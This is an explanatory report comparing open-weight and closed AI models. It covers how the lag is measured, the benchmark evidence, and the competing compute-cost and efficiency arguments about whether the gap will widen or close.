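# Will the capability gap between open-weight and closed AI models close or widen?

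## What the gap is and where it stood in December 2026

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and modify. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. The developer may still keep the training data and code private. A closed model is available only through its developer's own products or programming interface. Anthropic's Claude models, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's main GPT models are closed. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai. For example, Moonshot AI's page *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face provides the files of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, instructions for running them, and the company's own license.

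The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones for years. A developer can monitor, restrict or withdraw a closed model, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Defenders of computer networks therefore have only until open models catch up to prepare, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. Buyers may accept the gap in exchange for a cheaper model. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 a task for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $6.12 for Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, which came out four months later.

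The frontier here means the highest capability that any publicly available model has reached at a given date. Unreleased models do not count, so the gap between what the leading developers have and what the public can download may be larger than any figure below.

### Lag, catch-up time and score gap

Forecasts of the gap often confuse three quantities. The lag is how long ago a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's current level. Catch-up time is the time from a closed model's release until an open-weight model first matches it. The score gap is the difference in points between the best closed model and the best open-weight model, measured on the same scale on the same day.

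Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how the catch-up time, the lag and the score gap differ. Moonshot published its weights on November 4, 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) scored it at 337 points on the Progress Index, a common scale for models of different years from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Kimi's release, so the catch-up time for Fable 5.1 is 64 days, and that number is final. The lag was also 64 days on November 4, but it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, and by December 3 it was 93 days. Claude Fable 5.2 then led the index with 368 points, which made the score gap 31 points. The catch-up time for Fable 5.2 could not yet be known. The headline of EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) wrongly gave the 93-day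 lag as the time Kimi had needed to catch up.

The size of the gap also depends on the starting date. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had been selling access to the same model since October 23. Counting from that day, Kimi took 52 days to match Fable 5.1.

If the frontier rises steadily, the gap in points is roughly the lag in months multiplied by the points the frontier gains each month. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without such reasoning gained 6 points a year. With a constant lag of four months, open-weight models would be 2 points behind at 6 points a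 year, almost 5 behind at 14, and more than 9 behind if the pace doubled to 28. The score gap can therefore widen even if open-weight developers take no longer than before to catch up.

Something close to this may have happened in the fall of 2026. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166 on the ECI. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a score of 174 for Fable 5.2, which was higher than the earlier trend would have predicted. Assuming Kimi K3.1 Pro also matches Fable 5.1 on the ECI, it was 8 points behind Fable 5.2 in early December, with a lag of three months. In the spring, an 8-point gap had corresponded to a lag of four months.

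### Where the estimates stood

Raschka's estimate is one of several current ones. Epoch AI averages the lag on the ECI over longer periods. It also keeps a separate cybersecurity index, which is the source of the figures in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Its running list of results, *Open-weight models*, adds a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. The US government tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July.

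| Source | Published | What it measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | ECI, average since January 2023 | best at each date | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | ECI, average since January 2026 | best at each date | 4 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | five domains | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | overall capability | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
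| AISI | July 2026 | cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | visual reasoning | best tested | about 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Progress Index | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

Ergo is the leading American open-weight model, so by Raschka's measure the best American release was about three months behind the best Chinese one.

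The rise from three to four months in Epoch AI's averages is weak evidence of a widening gap. The earlier estimate was 3.5 months before rounding, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.3, so the newer figure falls within that interval. The gap at a given time can also differ a lot from the average. According to Epoch AI, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was on par with the best closed model in the summer of 2024, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

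Epoch AI's May figures appear to conflict. They put the lag at four months and the score gap at 8 points, but at 14 points a year the frontier takes almost seven months to rise by 8. Most of the discrepancy comes from how Epoch AI measures the lag. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. Because ECI scores have a margin of error, Epoch AI treated two models as level if the open-weight one scored higher in at least 5 percent of resampled versions of the data. An open-weight model can therefore count as level with a closed model that scores a few points higher. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have a strictly higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

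The frontier also moves in steps, and its pace varies. GPT-5 reached 150 points on August 7, 2025, and no closed model scored clearly higher until Gemini 3 Pro on November 18. Epoch's method counts from the last day of such a plateau and Raschka's from the first, so their results for an open-weight model at 150 points would differ by more than three months. After that plateau, the frontier gained almost 9 points in the five months to late April 2026, so eight points corresponded to fewer months in that period than the long-run average implies.

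### Why the answers differ

Much of the variation in the table depends on whether developers could have seen the test beforehand. As of about mid-2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by roughly four to six months on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on eight private ones. These figures are catch-up times, measured from when a closed model reaches a score to when an open-weight model does. On both sets of benchmarks, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and has grown since.

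DeepSeek V4 Pro is the clearest example. By DeepSeek's own results, it was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI, which committed to its list of benchmarks in advance and included non-public ones, found that it matched GPT-5, which was eight months old. On a public set of competition mathematics problems, it solved 97 percent and GPT-5.5 solved 100 percent. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a command-line tool in another programming language, it scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. On ARC-AGI-2, a semi-private set of abstract puzzles, it scored 46 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 79 percent. GLM-5.2 showed the same pattern two months later, scoring 99 percent on the same mathematics problems and 42 percent on PortBench.

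Epoch AI's explanation is that open-weight developers plausibly tune their models harder to public benchmarks. Another possible explanation is that some public tests have become too easy. Every strong model scores above 95 percent on CAISI's public mathematics sets, so they can no longer show a gap. PortBench is unpublished, but it is also a long programming job, so secrecy may not account for the whole difference. Hosting errors can also lower open-weight models' scores, because evaluators who want to protect their questions often run these models through outside providers. Such errors cannot explain the eight-month gap that CAISI measured, because CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud hardware that it configured itself, and first reproduced one of the developer's published results to rule out mistakes. The private figures are probably the safer guide for a forecast about real work, because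 developers have not seen their customers' tasks either.

The size of the gap can depend on the kind of task, even for one model in one month. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluator Arena's front-end coding tests, so by that measure there was no lag, as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported. A week later, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of the same model's hacking ability. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. On a set of 41 browser vulnerabilities, it never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most severe outcome, while the strongest models did so on 20 on average.

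The gap in cybersecurity also seems to depend on task length. AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short, narrow exercises and almost seven behind on simulated networks, though it tested fewer networks and regards them as weaker evidence. Both figures were an improvement on the six to ten months AISI had measured through most of 2025. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so Barry's figure of six to seven months in October does not show that the gap widened again. The evidence is mixed on whether open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity than in general. Epoch's figures suggest they are, but CAISI placed GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall and only four months behind in cybersecurity.

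The size of the gap varies by weeks or months depending on the general index used. Raschka puts Kimi K3 95 days behind when its weights came out at the end of July. It scored 157 on the ECI, a level OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had passed on March 5, so the lag by point scores alone is nearly five months. Artificial Analysis also publishes a second scale, the Intelligence Index, for comparing new releases. On October 23, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on this index, ahead of Fable 5.1 and 3 points below the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. By December 4, EconoTimes put the same model 11 to 12 points below the top. New closed models account for part of that jump, but Artificial Analysis changes the tests behind this index from version to version, so the two readings may not be comparable. Raschka used the Progress Index for that reason. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) goes further,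 arguing that every benchmark is a product of its era and that no single set can measure the gap over its whole history.

### The four forecasts

From much the same numbers people draw four different forecasts, some of which have already come due in earlier versions.

- **A wider gap.** Frontier models need computing power that only a few closed developers can pay for, so open-weight developers will fall further behind in months as well as in points.
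- **A closed gap.** Methods that make training cheaper spread quickly, so followers will need less and less time to repeat what the leaders have done, until the lag all but disappears.
- **Convergence.** Extra computing power will buy ever smaller gains at the frontier, so the score gap will shrink until the models are interchangeable for most uses, even if the lag in months stays where it is.
- **A steady lag.** Closed developers will keep pulling ahead and open-weight developers will keep catching up some months later, as they have done repeatedly since 2022.

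## The case for a widening gap: frontier compute and its cost

People who expect open-weight models to fall further behind start with compute, the calculation used to train, test and run models. More compute has produced better models for a decade, and each leading model needs more than the one before, which raises the cost. A closed developer can recover that cost by selling access, but a developer that publishes its weights lets other companies sell the same model without having paid to train it. On this view, fewer organizations each year will be able to afford to train a frontier model and give it away.

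The leading developers tell their investors much the same. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent investors a letter in April 2026 presenting its compute capacity as its advantage over Anthropic. Within days, Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's capacity. Because both companies want investors to believe that compute decides which developer leads, their spending is better evidence for that claim than what they tell investors.

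### What a frontier model costs

In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the training cost of 41 models that were among the ten most compute-intensive when released. They counted the electricity and the share of the hardware's value that the final training run used up. By this measure, the cost had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90 percent interval from 2.0 to 2.9. OpenAI's GPT-4, the most expensive model in the set, cost $40 million. The hardware cost about $800 million to buy, which is closer to what a newcomer would have to raise, or to the value of the hardware it would have to rent. If the trend continued, the largest run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027, and Cottier and colleagues concluded that only the best-funded organizations could then pay for frontier models.

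That forecast is hard to check because closed developers now disclose little. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth at 3.5-fold a year for training costs and fivefold for training compute. Annual gains of about 49 percent in chip performance per dollar roughly account for the difference. If costs grew 3.5-fold a year from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, the most expensive run would cost about $2.6 billion by July 2026. If they grew 2.4-fold a year, it would cost about $740 million. Yet Poleg's chart in *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch AI's database of models, shows only hundreds of millions of dollars for that month, about ten times the cost of GPT-4. The database probably lacks the largest recent runs, since Epoch AI has little data on closed frontier models after early 2025.

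Company budgets are a better guide. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure.

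The labs rent most of this capacity from larger companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together spent nearly half a trillion dollars on capital projects in 2025, and this spending had grown 70 percent a year since GPT-4, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*. Bogaart and colleagues projected spending of $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027.

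Open-weight developers work on a much smaller scale. Moonshot AI raised $3.5 billion in July 2026 at a valuation of $35 billion, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline gives the valuation in Singapore dollars. That would have covered about a month of Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill. The company was worth less than the $38 billion that Epoch AI estimates as the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt data center. Shen (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers for Kimi K3 that month because demand had exceeded its compute.

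Sales do not make up the difference. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that publish weights, are listed in Hong Kong and so must report their accounts. In the first half of 2026, MiniMax had revenue of $117 million and spent $297 million on research and development, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). The figures in Z.ai's announcement of the same title (2026) were about $142 million and $317 million. Both companies relied on investors to pay for their research. Over the same six months, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion, more than the $8.9 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

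### Why efficiency may not make up for compute

A developer with less compute can keep up if it uses it more efficiently. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho examined how much this can help. Ho noted that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more. A lab with a tenth of its rivals' compute would need to be ten times as efficient to match them. But its rivals can adopt the same methods, and if both sides benefit equally, the tenfold gap remains. Efficiency gains can close the gap only if they help the lab with less compute much more than its rivals.

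Ho doubts that poorer labs will find better methods faster than rich ones. Poorer labs have a reason to be inventive, and a rich lab may avoid risky ideas because a failed run costs it much more. DeepSeek, for example, developed influential methods. But researchers need compute to find out whether an idea works at scale, and some inventions yield larger gains in larger models, including the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The richest labs also pay early-career researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, after adjusting for purchasing power. Two rich labs, OpenAI and Google, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

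Labs that are behind benefit from copying the leaders, but the leaders can also copy from them, especially from those that publish their models. Even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run, during which the leader would move ahead. Ho thinks distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is the most promising way for poorer labs to keep up, and guesses that it shrinks a tenfold disadvantage severalfold but doesn't eliminate it.

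The main dispute is over how much of an advantage experiments give the leader. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only 9.6 percent going to the final training runs of released models. Ho counts the rest as an advantage because it let OpenAI test far more ideas. But most of those tests are meant to find out what works, and a follower that can learn this from the leader's products and publications might skip them and build a similar model for a fraction of the original cost.

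If followers could imitate leading models cheaply, most of their compute budgets should go to final training runs. Using listing documents, Denain and Wu estimated that final runs took 22.6 percent of MiniMax's $141 million in compute spending and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's $216 million, over twelve-month periods ending in 2025. MiniMax's larger share fits the idea of cheap imitation, but it falls to about 12 percent when its video models are excluded. Both companies evidently still spent heavily on exploration. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers three companies and the estimates have wide error bars.

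"Tenfold" seems to understate the difference between individual companies. OpenAI's research budget for 2024 was 23 times Z.ai's and 35 times MiniMax's, even though the two Chinese figures cover later periods.

Ho concludes that labs with a tenth of the compute probably cannot compete fully at the frontier, although a large algorithmic breakthrough could change that. Ho thinks the gap between American and Chinese labs is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years and might widen, partly because of export controls on chips. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that it may already be widening. But Ho also says that the lag of open models has been roughly constant so far. The argument supports a persistent gap more strongly than a growing one.

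### A formula for the lag

A simple formula shows why those two predictions differ. It is an illustration, and its inputs are rough.

Suppose that capability depends only on effective compute, meaning a developer's compute multiplied by its algorithmic efficiency, or how much capability it gets from each unit. The leader's compute grows at a yearly logarithmic rate g, and its efficiency at a rate a. Fourfold growth a year, for example, means g = ln 4, or about 1.39. The follower differs from the leader in three ways:

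- It has 1/k of the leader's compute, where k is the compute ratio.
- It uses the methods that the leader had d years ago, because methods take time to spread. This divides its efficiency by e^(a·d).
- It saves work by imitating the leader, mainly through distillation, which makes its compute go m times as far.

The follower's effective compute is therefore the leader's divided by (k/m)·e^(a·d). The leader's effective compute grows at the rate g + a, so the leader passed the follower's present level some time ago, and that time is the lag:

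lag = (ln(k/m) + a·d) / (g + a)

The table assumes that methods take three months to spread and that efficiency triples every year. OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, and the compute in frontier training runs has grown fivefold a year. The last column shows growth slowing to 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which the computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing.

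| Compute ratio (k) | Saving from imitation (m) | Lag at 4× growth | Lag at 5× growth | Lag at 2.5× growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 (none) | 12 months | 11 months | 15 months |
| 10 | 4 | 6 months | 5 months | 7 months |
| 30 | 1 (none) | 18 months | 16 months | 22 months |
| 30 | 4 | 11 months | 10 months | 14 months |

The lag grows only if the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's rises. If both quadruple their compute every year, the follower stays the same number of months behind, however high costs climb. If the leader quadruples its compute while the follower only doubles its own, the ratio doubles every year and the lag grows by about 3.3 months a year. Because the formula uses logarithms, a long lead requires a very large compute advantage. Going from 10 to 30 times the follower's compute adds only about five months.

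The formula roughly fits the measured lags. With fourfold growth, a lag of four to eight months implies that k is between 1.7 and 4 times m. If k is 10, imitation must make a follower's compute go about 2.5 to 6 times as far, which agrees with Ho's guess of several-fold. If k is 30, imitation must make it go 7 to 17 times as far, which is more than Ho expects. The best open-weight labs may therefore have more compute than MiniMax or Z.ai, or imitation may save more compute than Ho thinks. Compute may also matter less than the formula assumes, since the formula leaves out talent, private data and how well a lab divides its compute between research, training and serving customers.

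### Whether the compute ratio has risen

The obvious objection to a widening gap is that the lag has hardly changed despite much higher spending. Capital spending by the five big cloud companies quadrupled after GPT-4's release, but Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose only from about 3.5 months in 2025 to 4 months in 2026. This does not refute the argument, because under the formula the lag stays constant if both sides' compute grows at the same pace. But anyone who predicts a wider gap has to show that the compute ratio is rising, not just that the leaders are spending more.

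There is no good public data series for the ratio. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates the compute available to individual developers, but so far it covers only five American ones. For the years up to 2025, the best evidence is indirect. Ho found that the difference in training compute between open models and the frontier had grown, though not dramatically, and weakly guessed that the ratio of total compute had not changed much. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's compute grew from the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later. If Ho's guess is right, the followers' compute must have grown almost as fast, from a much smaller base.

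The 2026 accounts suggest that MiniMax and Z.ai no longer keep pace with the leaders' spending. MiniMax's research and development expenses rose 139 percent from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, mainly because it bought more cloud services for training. Z.ai's rose 34 percent. Together, the two companies spent about $814 million on research and development and on serving customers, twice as much as a year earlier at a constant exchange rate. At Epoch AI's growth rates, OpenAI's compute spending would have tripled in that time and Anthropic's would have quadrupled. The leaders' spending advantage over these two companies therefore grew by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 2. By the formula, that adds two or three months of lag.

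The real change could be smaller for several reasons. The Chinese accounts include salaries, which may have grown more slowly than compute spending. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had to buy part of its capacity under short-term contracts, which its filing describes as costing "significantly more" than its multi-year deals. Its spending therefore overstates how much compute it bought. Much of the leaders' new compute also went to serving a surge of customers, which does not directly improve the next model. The most serious problem is that Moonshot, which made the best open-weight model of late 2026, does not publish accounts comparable to those of MiniMax and Z.ai. Its $3.5 billion funding round may have let it expand much faster than those two companies.

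The lag did not clearly grow by two or three months during 2026 either. The ratio may have risen less for the best open-weight lab than for the listed companies, or imitation may have become more valuable at the same time. The effect may also be delayed. Denain and Wu match a company's compute spending to the models it releases a quarter later, so spending from the first half of 2026 would show up in models released from April to September. Anthropic spent more on compute in the third quarter than in the whole first half, and that spending would show up in models released from October to December. The unusually high score of Claude Fable 5.2 in November is consistent with a delay, but it is only one model.

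### How far the ratio could rise

The leading labs can afford to pull further ahead over the next few years. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, most of it on compute and infrastructure, and had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, as Nolan reported. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study of Anthropic's construction plans, found that a lack of financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

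A shortage of compute also favors the labs that can pay most. Bogaart and colleagues reported estimates that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply them is growing three- to fourfold. Epoch AI estimated that the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, and named OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely causes. Smaller labs that rent chips have to bid in the same market.

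But the leaders' compute cannot grow faster than the world's forever. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute. If their compute quadrupled every year while the world's tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. After that, they could grow no faster than the supply of chips. Sustaining fourfold annual growth would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

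Such a slowdown would stop the ratio from rising if smaller labs' compute kept pace with the world's supply, but it would not necessarily shorten the lag. In the formula, with a ratio of 10 and a fourfold saving from imitation, slowing growth from fourfold to 2.5-fold lengthens the lag from six months to seven, because the follower takes longer to catch up with the leader's earlier models. Open-weight developers would gain only if their own compute grew faster than the leaders' or they found a more efficient way to copy them.

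## The case for a closing gap: efficiency gains that spread

Any fixed level of AI capability becomes cheaper to reach over time, even though the frontier becomes more expensive every year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to classify pictures from ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell by a factor of 200 in four years, or almost fourfold a year. Language models became cheaper at a similar pace. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of cloud computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

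A developer that cannot afford to build this year's best model may therefore soon be able to afford an equally capable one. People who expect the gap to close think the delay before followers can match the best model will keep shrinking. For that to happen, costs must fall fast, and the savings must help followers more than leaders.

### How fast the cost falls

Part of the saving comes from better chips, but more comes from algorithmic efficiency. The standard historical estimate is from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper starts from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a language model's error from its number of parameters and the amount of text it learned from. It then lets each parameter and each word of text count for more every year, and finds the growth rate that best fits the results of about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It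 estimates that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months, which is an efficiency gain of slightly less than threefold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that, at threefold a year, a model that needed 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2022 would need about 1,000 in 2024.

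This estimate covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Newer estimates include the following, some of which also capture part of the later training that teaches models to reason:

- Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on one scale, using the method behind the ECI. They measured how much capability extra compute bought within three generations of Meta's Llama models, and credited the rest of the frontier's gains to better algorithms and data.
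- Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models without reasoning. They separated gains that all developers shared from advantages specific to one company. The shared gains came to 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or three- to fourfold a year.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI. For each level of capability, it tracks the smallest amount of compute with which any model had reached that level.
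- In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho surveyed the published estimates and gave a personal best guess for all stages of training.

| Source | Models from | Central estimate, per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | about 3-fold | 2- to 6-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | up to 2025 | 6-fold | 1- to 50-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2022–2025 | 3- to 4-fold | – |
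| MIRI | 2023–2025 | 20-fold | 2- to 200-fold |
| Epoch AI | (survey) | 10-fold | 2- to 50-fold |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). The ranges of estimates are wide mainly because closed developers rarely disclose how much compute they used and few benchmarks stay useful long enough to show a trend.

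MIRI's estimate is the most relevant to open-weight developers, but it is one of the least reliable. It measures how fast the compute needed for a capability falls once some model has shown it. This can be faster than progress at the frontier, because later developers know the goal is within reach and can train on the earlier model's outputs. The median across capability levels was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was almost 60-fold, but individual levels ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold. Some of this variation has little to do with real progress. For example, xAI's Grok 3 used a lot of compute to reach one level, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less. Newer models may also be better tuned to the benchmarks. In the discussion below *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic who raised these problems still expected the compute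 needed for one score to fall about 13-fold in a year.

Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model was more capable and took roughly a tenth of the compute to train, but it costs more to run because it writes much longer answers. Running costs are also falling, though more slowly than MIRI's figures show for training. *The Price of Progress* (2025) adjusts the fall in open-weight model prices for cheaper hardware and estimates the remaining efficiency gain at about threefold a year.

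Much of the progress may come from better data rather than better algorithms. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at a tenfold yearly gain, efficiency would have improved about a million-fold. Ho doubts that changes in model design could explain so much. Developers now filter their training text heavily and add text generated by other models. Gains from better data may spread less easily, because a developer can publish a new design without the data that made it work.

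Suppose a follower has a tenth of the compute that went into a new closed model, and quadruples its compute every year. If the compute needed to match that model falls threefold a year, the follower can catch up after 11 months. If it falls tenfold, the follower needs seven or eight months, and if it falls 20-fold, about six. The measured lags of three to eight months fit the faster declines better, unless the best open-weight developers have more than a tenth of the leaders' compute.

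But rapid efficiency gains do not by themselves shrink the lag. If compute requirements fall tenfold every year, the follower takes seven or eight months to match this year's best model and just as long to match next year's. For the gap to close, the follower has to catch up faster each year or narrow its compute disadvantage.

### Why cheaper training also helps the leaders

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of capability. The performance effect lets every developer, including the richest, get more from the same budget. If efficiency triples, a company with $10 million can train a model that used to cost $30 million, and a company with $100 million can train one that would have cost $300 million. Existing capabilities therefore spread to more developers, but the richer company still reaches new ones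 first.

A developer whose compute does not grow falls further behind the frontier despite efficiency gains. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built in 2025, the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, and better algorithms and data alone would have added about 0.3. A developer with constant compute would therefore fall another five and a half months behind each year. The 0.3 estimate is uncertain and could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5.

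Efficiency gains that everyone shares can shorten the lag without reducing the score gap. On scales like the ECI, capability rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so tripling everyone's efficiency adds about the same number of points to the leader and the follower. The lag shrinks only because the frontier moves faster, which means the leader passed the follower's level more recently. In the lag formula, if efficiency grew tenfold a year instead of threefold, a six-month lag would shrink by just one month, to five. How fast methods spread can matter as much as how fast they improve, since the lag would fall below four months if methods also took one month to spread instead of three.

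*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a frontier developer whose spending grows exponentially with one whose budget stays fixed. Both benefit from the same improvements in chips and algorithms. On any measure with an upper limit, the gap between their scores eventually falls to zero because both approach the limit. On a measure without one, the gap disappears only if scores grow more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow.

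The same models can therefore converge on one measure and diverge on another. The share of one-hour tasks that a model completes cannot exceed 100 percent, so the smaller developer eventually catches up. The length of task that a model can complete half the time has no such limit, so the frontier developer's lead keeps growing. Even on a measure with an upper limit, the gap widens before it closes, and catching up can take a long time. It takes longer if the leaders keep more of their methods secret.

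### How methods reach other developers

Methods can spread through papers, but closed developers now publish much less. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues thought that new methods had since spread mainly through employees who changed companies. Researchers also talk to each other, and they can work out a method from public information. Public weights help because anyone can examine how the model is built.

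When one laboratory succeeds, others can put their effort into a goal they know they can reach, and sometimes that knowledge is enough for them to follow. Ho gave two examples for Epoch AI. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several other developers produced reasoning models within months, some with several times less compute. DeepSeek's R1 followed in about four months and, by Epoch AI's estimates, used about a tenth of o1's training compute, though the figure for o1 is speculative.

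The second example is better evidence for a closing gap, because it involved rival companies and a major advance at the frontier. But it may be unusual, because most innovations bring much smaller efficiency gains. The first reasoning models brought a gain of roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics tests, so a follower that adopted the method quickly could jump ahead.

Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model, uses a form of linear attention, a method that came from university research. A standard Transformer compares each new piece of text with everything before it, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, so the work grows only in proportion to the length. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert traced one such design, Gated DeltaNet, which appeared in late 2024 and built on an earlier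 design called Mamba. Academics did much of the work. Moonshot presented a related design, Kimi Delta Attention, in its Kimi Linear paper and used it at frontier scale in K3 in July 2026, less than two years after Gated DeltaNet appeared. Alibaba's latest Qwen models and Nvidia's Nemotron models also use related designs.

Moonshot reports that K3 has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of its predecessor, Kimi K2. It credits the new attention design, a change in how information passes between layers, and better training and data recipes. K3 also activates only 16 of its 896 experts (specialized parts of the network) at a time. K2 first came out in July 2025, so the gain took about a year. A 2.5-fold gain per year is near the bottom of the published estimates, so K3's strong results probably also came from more compute, better training after the pretraining stage, or learning from rivals'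 outputs.

Lambert thinks Chinese developers are more efficient partly because following costs less than pioneering. American labs spend heavily on attempting large advances with untested methods, while a follower can concentrate on methods that have already worked. After K3's announcement, Lambert estimated that the lag had fallen to perhaps three to five months, from a disputed six to nine.

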